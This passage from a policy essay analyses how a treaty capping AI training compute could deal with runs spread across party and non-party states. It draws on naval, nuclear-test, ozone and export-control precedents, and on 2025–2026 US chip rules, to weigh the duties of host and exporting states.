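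Scher and Thiergart explain that in many verification methods, the monitored party makes a claim and then gives inspectors enough access to confirm it. C can refuse to do either. The MIRI draft's challenge inspections, which require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours, do not bind C, and neither does the draft's ban on hiding things from other countries' satellites. Article X only encourages parties to cooperate in detecting dangerous AI work in non-parties. The Executive Council may ask C for information, but C does not have to reply.

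The best evidence is in A, which can order the company to hand over its records of the model's size and the number of training tokens. If the run's total, calculated from these records, were 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors who had verified 0.9×10²⁴ in A and B could conclude, without entering C, that about 1.1×10²⁴ took place somewhere else.

They would not need an exact figure either. With 0.9×10²⁴ FLOP inside, anything more than 0.1×10²⁴ outside puts the run over the cap, and 550 H100s could do that in about two days. Export records might show that C had the chips, and network records in A and B might show regular exchanges with C for three weeks. Together these would make a strong case, though C's operator could still say that most of its chips were working for another customer. A court could decide the case in C's absence more easily than if C had joined the agreement, because it would not have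 to judge whether C had acted lawfully.

The evidence is much weaker if the company lies about the tokens and C says nothing. A treaty could deal with this by putting the burden of proof on the developer. A company in A that wanted to use a site in C for part of a run above the reporting threshold would first have to get C's written consent to monitoring there. Without that consent, A would have to forbid the company from using the site for the run. Some honest companies would lose access to cheap chips in C, but they could rent chips in a country that is party to the treaty instead.

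### Warships, nuclear tests and refrigerants

In 1922 five powers agreed to limit their navies. Article XV of the *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) applied the parties' limits on size and guns to any warship that their shipyards built for a country outside the treaty. A British yard could build a battleship for Brazil, for example, but not one above 35,000 tons. Under Article XVI, Britain would have had to tell the other parties the ship's size and the dates on which the yard signed the contract and laid the keel. Article XVIII banned parties from selling or giving away their warships for use in a foreign navy.

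The treaty's wording is more useful for a compute limit than its numbers are. It banned any oversized battleship "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a party. Applied to a training run, this wording would cover both the company in A that directs the work and the data centre in B that hosts it. "Acquired by" would also cover a model that a company in C trained on its own and then sold to the company in A. A ban on directing and hosting would miss that case because no party did either, but under the treaty's wording A would still have to block the purchase.

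However, a shipyard normally built the whole ship and could tell how much it would weigh, while B's operator has only its own share of the run and may not know the total. The naval treaty also left Brazil free to build a larger ship at home.

The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water also required parties to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" such explosions anywhere. A party could not evade the ban by helping with a test in a country that had not signed. The same words in a compute treaty would cover B's 0.4 or 0.7×10²⁴ FLOP without C's agreement. They would also cover an engineer in A who advised a run in C.

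The ban on participation did not stop France and China, which stayed out of the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. These tests were no secret, because atmospheric explosions are hard to hide. As Scher and colleagues note, the treaty left out underground tests because they were difficult to detect. Computing in C is more like an underground test, so a cap that counts it depends on what the parties can learn from their own companies.

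The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, put pressure on countries that had not joined by requiring parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from them and, later, exports to them. The protocol's accounting rules added to this pressure. A country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A party that made 100 tonnes and exported 30 was therefore counted as consuming 70 tonnes if the exports went to another party, but 100 if they went to a non-party. Counting the whole training run follows the same principle, because A cannot reduce its total by moving work to C.

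By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the protocol. The trade bans probably helped, since a country that stayed out would eventually have lost its suppliers and customers among the parties. But developing countries also had extra time to comply, and China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help pay for the change. The record therefore supports combining trade controls with assistance, but is weak evidence for trade controls alone. The protocol also let the parties exempt a non-party from the bans if it followed the rules and supplied data. A compute treaty could offer C the same terms.

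### German submarines from a Dutch office

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 banned the construction or acquisition of submarines "in Germany". In July 1922 three German shipyards founded a design company in The Hague with money from the German navy. The company was legally Dutch, but its leading staff worked in Kiel until 1925. Its engineers designed submarines that shipyards in Rotterdam, Cádiz and Finland built for foreign customers. The Netherlands, Spain and Finland were not parties to the treaty. Germans helped train the crews and took part in sea trials, and several of the boats served as prototypes for submarines that Germany built later. One of the Finnish boats was the prototype for the German Type II.

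The German navy recorded some of this in a secret 1937 history, *Fight of the Navy against the Versailles treaty, 1919 to 1935*, which prosecutors used at the Nuremberg trials. The index to Harvard Law School's copy lists secret submarine construction abroad between 1927 and 1931. According to the trial transcript on the website PHDN, Erich Raeder, the navy's former commander, said it had tried to keep to the letter of the treaty while still making progress. A transcript at Harvard Law School records that when prosecutors later questioned Raeder about submarines, his lawyer objected that the meaning of the treaty's submarine article was a legal matter, but the judges allowed the question.

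The words "in Germany" in the Versailles treaty gave the German navy an argument, right or wrong, that the wording of the Washington treaty would have made much harder to make. A ban on training above the cap "on a party's territory" would give the company in A the same argument. The company would also be in a better position than the navy, because it could download the finished model from C in minutes, while Germany got designs and experience from the work abroad but still had to build its own submarines.

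### The MIRI draft's measures towards non-parties

The MIRI draft aims to prevent this problem by keeping non-parties from having enough chips. Article I reserves for parties the AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article VI, the technical body would normally refuse any sale of AI chips or chip-making equipment to a non-party. It would also have to authorise and track sales of other advanced chips. The draft defines these as anything made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which would include many ordinary electronics.

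Non-parties could still rent chips covered by the agreement, and the technical body would monitor their use. Scher and colleagues also mention the harsher options of banning these rentals and cutting off non-parties' access to AI models over the internet.

If C trained or hosted large models anyway, the parties could use the measures listed in Article XII, which are trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, or in an emergency, a party could sabotage the project with a cyber operation, seize the chips or bomb the hardware. The party would need credible evidence, and would have to act proportionately and explain its reasons publicly. The Executive Council would review the action.

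According to MIRI's summary, Article I does not oblige other parties to enforce the ban against outsiders, but they must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by those that do. B could therefore decline to impose sanctions on C, but it could not help C get around other parties' sanctions. The draft does not define a reasonable measure. B might consider sanctions on C's data centres reasonable but not an air strike, and it would want to know who decides.

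Article XII also has a drafting problem. It allows action against a non-party's activities "in violation of" the draft's articles, but C is not a party, so under the Vienna Convention the articles do not bind it and it cannot violate them. The wording is presumably meant to cover activities that would be violations if C were a party. Under Article II, unauthorised AI development above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, so a run in C at twice the cap could justify military action.

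### Whether staying out would be attractive

Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to join. The United States and China have enormous influence, and parties could own chips and run existing AI models without fear of attack. A state that stayed out would have trouble buying chips and would risk sanctions or worse. It would not save on membership fees, because members of the Executive Council pay for the regular budget.

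This argument is stronger over several years than at the start, because AI chips typically last only a few years and a ban on new sales would gradually leave C with old hardware. At the start, C's existing 250 or 550 chips would be enough for the example run, and they would become more valuable when the treaty took effect. If only computing inside the agreement counted, C could charge developers a premium for helping them avoid the cap. Counting the whole run removes most of that business, at least with honest companies from the parties.

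Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the NPT, with 191 parties, did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel from acquiring nuclear weapons outside it, or North Korea from leaving to continue its programme. A few determined holdouts matter more for their treaty than for the NPT, because theirs aims to prevent even one superintelligent system.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes, more pessimistically, that NATO's members and China sign but some countries with modest AI capabilities do not. If one of those countries gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories, Finke thinks a party might try to leave under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. That would be difficult under the MIRI draft, because Article 62 applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and the draft's many rules about non-parties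 clearly show that they foresaw this one.

A party could still use the draft's withdrawal clause, which requires it to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters. Finke recommends four months, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre, so that signatories could respond before an outsider caught up. Shorter notice would make it easier to join the treaty but also to leave it.

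### Sovereignty, force and unequal access

C's government could object that it is being made to obey a treaty it rejected. Refusing to sell chips to C places no legal obligation on it, and states may generally choose what they export, though an earlier agreement might limit that choice. Under Article 30 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, when two states share one treaty and only one of them has joined another, the treaty they share governs their relations. If A had promised C open trade in chips, the compute treaty would not release A from that promise, so A would need an exception in the trade agreement, such as one for national security.

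Force is much harder to justify. The MIRI draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a run at twice the cap made one imminent. The parties promise one another not to treat protective actions as aggression, but C and its allies outside the treaty have made no such promise and keep whatever rights they have under the Charter.

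Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way against threats they consider grave enough, citing the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. These cases are evidence that governments sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, but they don't establish that doing so is lawful. Scher and colleagues also argue that clear rules would deter violations and make misuse of force less likely. That may be true among the parties, but a non-party could read Article XII as a threat and hide its chips or look for a powerful protector.

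In the example, force would also be unnecessary, because the run depends on a company in A, and A can stop it with a court order and a few arrests. The parties should have to use their powers over their own companies and data centres before taking any action against C.

Poorer countries would probably object most strongly to unequal access to chips. A non-party would struggle to buy chips even for medical research or running existing models, while the United States and China would keep theirs. Joining would help, but C would need American and Chinese inspectors to approve every run above 10²² FLOP, and it would have no vote on the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues see access to chips as a reward for accepting supervision, but C may think two rival powers are using a safety treaty to keep their lead.

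An exemption like the Montreal Protocol's would address part of this complaint. If C kept to the cap and let the technical body monitor its data centres, it could buy chips on the same terms as a party without accepting the rest of the treaty. The parties would also get the evidence they need to count the whole run. They would give up some of their leverage to make C join, but a non-party that keeps to the cap and admits inspectors is a much smaller problem than one that does neither.

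## Conditions on exported chips and the exporting state's responsibility

State D licensed the export of the 250 H100s in State C but neither directed nor hosted any of the run. But an export licence can include conditions that continue after the sale, and a government that imposes them learns about the chips and keeps some power over them. If D's conditions still applied when C's chips helped to train an illegal model, the other parties might ask why D did not prevent that use.

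### How a licence follows a chip abroad

D's officials ordinarily cannot give orders in C, so D regulates the chip instead. American export law covers the first shipment, any later shipment to a third country, and a transfer between owners in the same country. It also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the United States can control Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. A foreign buyer that breaks the export conditions may be beyond the reach of American courts, but it risks losing access to future chips.

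Suppose D's licence had every kind of condition that governments have used or proposed:

| Condition | What C's operator must do | What D could learn about the run |
|---|---|---|
| End user | Keep the chips under its own control | The operator's name |
| Location | Keep the chips at an agreed site | That 250 chips are in C |
| Resale | Ask D before selling the chips or moving them abroad | Any new owner |
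| Remote access | Ask D before renting chips to listed customers | The customer's name, if it is on the list |
| Training for named parties | Refuse to train models for them | The same, and perhaps the model's purpose |
| Reporting and inspection | File records and admit inspectors | Chip-hours, and whether the other reports are true |

D could not learn the run's total compute from any of this. A compute treaty would need a further condition barring the operator from using the chips for a large run without an identifying number from the technical body.

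Inspections also depend on C's government. Under an American policy of October 2022, if a foreign government blocks an inspection of a company for 60 days, the United States can put that company on a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, it can move the company to a trade blacklist. This puts pressure on C, but the example run would be over long before the first deadline.

Ansari points out that export controls rely on somebody being able to verify a chip's use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted customers from renting equivalent chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

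### The American record

The United States has tried most of these conditions and has changed its policy several times. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created an authorisation that let trusted data centres abroad receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, provided they met certain conditions.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025, went much further and would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 close partners. Most other countries would have had a basic quota of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. The rule would also have controlled the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including some that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. As the exporting state,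 the United States would therefore have kept some control over those models as well as the chips.

Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and allied governments before the announcement, and confusion afterwards about which parts still mattered. The administration did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, when it also removed the control on model parameters.

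Alongside the May announcement, the bureau issued guidance on training. A company might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew the provider would use them to train a model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance applied the same test to later transfers of the chips and to help from Americans. It linked a chip licence to a particular customer's training, as a compute treaty would have to. But the test depended on the model's purpose rather than its training compute, so a commercial model of any size could pass.

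In the same month, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The announcement did not mention a limit on training. Even if each chip were no faster than a B200, either company could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four hours, so a limit on the number of chips would not have enforced the MIRI cap.

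Policy towards China loosened at first. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau with a case-by-case review. The chips had to already be on sale in the United States, and exporters had to meet further conditions.

Chinese developers could legally rent chips abroad because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat supplying computing power through the cloud as an export. The bureau had reached that conclusion in 2009 and again in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, and in November the bureau issued a rule under its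 existing powers. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule's limit on renting to companies based in China and other listed countries applies even if the chip's current holder had no part in the original sale, and even if the chip has been put inside a foreign-made server. The Bureau of Industry and Security also now requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this licence requirement if the exporter files reports.

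### What is in force in December 2026

Three further measures are before Congress. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

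| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licence for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau and other listed countries | In force since 19 November; data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 |
| Licence for shipments to the five countries at risk of diversion | In force since 19 November |
| Case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China and Macau | In force since January |
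| AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced, and now formally rescinded |
| Mandatory location checks and the Blackwell ban | Bills, not yet law |

None of these measures limits the FLOP used in a training run. If the developer in A were French and State C were Norway, the measures would not restrict the example run at all.

On 30 November Nvidia announced conditions of its own, widening its oversight of how customers buy, install and use its chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that smaller cloud companies outside the United States will have to run Nvidia's free tracking software. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, adds that Nvidia will send inspectors to customers' sites. The company has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US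 Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

Voltgrid News cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually identify the country, but it might not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, which is just across a narrow strait. D also cannot use a location check to find out what a chip is doing, and C's chips could take part in the run without being moved.

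The feasibility of chip tracking is also disputed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "potentially infeasible", while a congressman says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them. The act might not require tracking signals. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March committee text lists "periodic" audits as one of about four options and gives Commerce up to a year to impose one. Rehman objects that an operator could remove incriminating hardware before an audit it expected. This objection is sound, so inspectors under a compute treaty should be able to arrive at short notice.

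### Do conditions make D answerable?

A state that sells chips without conditions or follow-up has little connection to a training run years later. D's conditions connect it more closely to the run. D has C's reports and may have location data from the manufacturer. It also has leverage, because C's operator will want newer chips, repairs and software updates.

D might one day be able to stop the computation as well. Ansari describes a proposed design in which small security blocks on the chip track a "usage allowance" that falls with each authorised computation. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, though nobody has built a working prototype. If D issued allowances weekly, each would cover about 0.15×10²⁴ FLOP for C's 250 chips. D could stop C's part of the run by refusing the next allowance.

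The opposing argument is that D's conditions only limit what C's operator may do. D did not choose the model, the data or the customer, and a ban on certain uses is nearly the opposite of an instruction to carry out the run. Such conditions fall well short of the effective control that the ICJ required in the contras' case. The rule on knowingly aiding another state's wrongful act also gives little basis for holding D responsible, since D sees at most a quarter of the run and may not know that the rest exists.

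Supplying chips, with or without conditions, seems too weak a basis on its own for attributing the training run to D. But the conditions affect what D should have known and could have done, so they matter to any duty D has accepted.

The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty takes this approach with weapons. Article 6 forbids a state to authorise an export if it knows at the time that the weapons would be used for genocide or certain other atrocities. Article 7 requires the exporter to assess several other risks. The exporter therefore answers for its own licensing decision, and not automatically for whatever the buyer does. Article 7 only encourages the exporter to reassess a licence if it later learns something relevant, which would be too weak for chips that D could still switch off.

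### Charging D, blaming D, or asking D for help

A treaty could count C's 0.5×10²⁴ FLOP against D's limit. Apart from the other objections to an export-based counting rule, a national allowance would be far too small for it. A million exported H100s could perform about 3×10²⁸ FLOP a year, or 10,000 times an allowance of 3.0×10²⁴. D would have to stop exporting chips or require buyers to do almost no training on them.

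A treaty could instead make D share responsibility for the breach if D knew enough and had enough power to prevent it. Or it could require D only to supply information and enforce its licences. The two rules work well together, with the second as the normal duty and shared responsibility only for an exporter that knowingly lets the run continue. A clause could read: "A Party that licensed the export of chips shall give the technical body its records of them, enforce the conditions of the licence, and use any power it has to stop the chips once it knows or should know that they are contributing to a run that will exceed the cap."

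| What D did | Result under this clause |
|---|---|
| Licensed the chips two years earlier and followed up every report | D hands over its records and has committed no breach |
| Ignored the fact that C's operator had stopped reporting | D has breached its duty to enforce the licence |
| Learned the run total on day 10, then issued another week's allowance | D shares responsibility with the states that failed to stop the run |
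| Told C's operator to host the run | The instruction may make the hosting D's own act |

The third case is the most important. On day 10 the run would have used about 0.87×10²⁴ FLOP, and the new allowance would carry C's chips past the cap. D could not claim that it had only sold hardware, because one of its officials had just authorised the next week's work. D would be responsible for that decision, but the run's FLOP would count only against the limits of the states that directed or hosted it.

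If only Nvidia held the relevant data, D would not automatically know what the company knew. But Faisal reports that Nvidia's software can track processors for US government audits, and a government that could get the data on request would have trouble explaining why it hadn't requested it.

### Obligations on nuclear material

Nuclear suppliers have attached conditions to their exports for decades. When Australia, Canada or the United States sells uranium for a foreign reactor, an agreement between the two governments normally requires peaceful use and international inspections. It also requires the supplier's consent for certain later steps, such as sending the material to a third country or separating plutonium from the used fuel. Operators and governments then record the material in their accounts as having an "obligation" to the supplier.

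The same material can have several obligations. If an American plant enriches Australian uranium, the product is subject to both countries' conditions, and 100 kg of it is listed as 100 kg in both sets of records. Adding the records would give 200 kg, but nobody needs that sum, because each supplier only wants to know whether the buyer has kept that supplier's conditions.

Obligations can also extend to what exported equipment produces. Some agreements cover plutonium made in a supplied reactor even if the fuel came from elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule's control on models similarly applied to those that foreign companies had made with the chips.

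A state that supplies nuclear technology is not responsible for everything in the buyer's nuclear programme. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes and called the test peaceful. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation, and the main suppliers formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter conditions. Critics blamed Canada for setting weak conditions, but India was still responsible for the test. A state that exports chips would be in much the same position if its licence conditions failed to prevent an illegal training run.

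### Mixed stocks of uranium and chips

Uranium from different suppliers often ends up in the same tank, where nobody can tell the atoms apart. Australia's agreements deal with this through two accounting principles. Under equivalence, the operator assigns the obligation to an equal quantity of material of at least the same quality, so it cannot use natural uranium to satisfy an obligation on enriched uranium. Under proportionality, if 600 kg of Australian uranium goes into a process with 400 kg of other uranium, 60% of what comes out carries the Australian obligation, including 60% of any plutonium that a reactor produces from it. Operators can sometimes exchange obligations between equivalent batches at different sites instead of shipping the material.

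Chips are easier to follow in one respect, because each has a serial number and remains identifiable when pooled with others. But a large data centre moves jobs between machines. Suppose C's operator has 1,000 H100s, of which D licensed 250, and the run uses 250 chips at a time. If the scheduling software records which chips did the work, D's share depends on those records and could be anything from zero to the full 0.5×10²⁴ FLOP. Without those records, proportionality would assign D's chips a quarter of the job, or 0.125×10²⁴ FLOP.

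A chip version of equivalence would need several things:

- a register that links each serial number to the exporting states and their conditions
- a common unit, preferably chip-hours adjusted for each chip's speed and measured utilisation
- a rule on quality, so that an operator could not exchange a cluster of H100s for the same nominal capacity in old chips scattered over twenty sites
- a way to end the obligation, such as verified destruction of the chip

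The rule on quality should compare what the chips can do together over the available network, as well as their rated speed, because methods like DiLoCo have made scattered chips more useful for training.

Proportionality cannot be applied to the model. An accountant can label 25% of a stock of plutonium, but a quarter of a model's parameters does not provide a quarter of its capability, and every parameter reflects the work at all three sites. Any right of consent for D would therefore have to cover the whole model, which would give D a veto over something that A and B mostly trained. D should keep its obligation on the chips and leave the model to the treaty's general rules.

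Even perfect accounts would not stop an operator from substituting one supply of chips for another. When the United States agreed to resume nuclear trade with India in the 2000s, critics objected that imported fuel for India's civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons. C's operator could do the same by moving ordinary customers onto D's 250 chips and running the illegal job on 250 of the other chips. D's conditions should therefore apply to the whole data centre where its chips are. The threshold in the new American rule already works much like this.

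### Exporters that ask less and buyers that go elsewhere

Suppose D requires weekly reports from C, while another exporter, State F, sells the same chips with no conditions. As with host states, a rule based only on actual knowledge would favour F over D because F never asked for reports.

The words "should know" remove part of F's advantage, but F could still argue that it had no means of finding out. A better treaty would set minimum conditions that every exporting party must impose, so that F would breach it by selling without them. The treaty could also protect an exporter that imposed the conditions, checked the reports and acted on warnings. If C's operator then deceived D with false records, D would have to cooperate but would not have breached the treaty.

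Buyers can also avoid conditions by changing suppliers. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays the research firm's estimate that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business since the November rule. The firm expects that Chinese laboratories may move training back to China. These delays and cancellations, along with Chinese companies' shift in spending to domestic chips, suggest that buyers respond quickly, but a few weeks of data cannot show how much training will move permanently. China's Commerce Ministry has also threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

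Buyers can also avoid the conditions by smuggling chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If that figure includes power for servers and cooling, it corresponds to roughly a million H100s. Stricter conditions raise the reward for smuggling, so an exporting state that adds them without paying for inspections may end up knowing less about where its chips are.

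Nuclear suppliers had the same trouble with competition. In the early 1970s the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc. Over the following decade it lost much of that market to European and Soviet suppliers, partly because its conditions were stricter and partly because it had stopped taking new orders in 1974. To prevent undercutting, the Nuclear Suppliers Group later adopted a rule that if one member refuses to sell equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses, the others are supposed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale.

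Chip exporters could adopt that rule more easily than nuclear suppliers did, because so few countries make advanced chips. Ansari warns that this concentration may end before the hardware controls are developed. Exporters that want common conditions should agree on the ones they can already enforce, such as serial numbers, customer records and short-notice inspections, before buyers have more suppliers to choose from.
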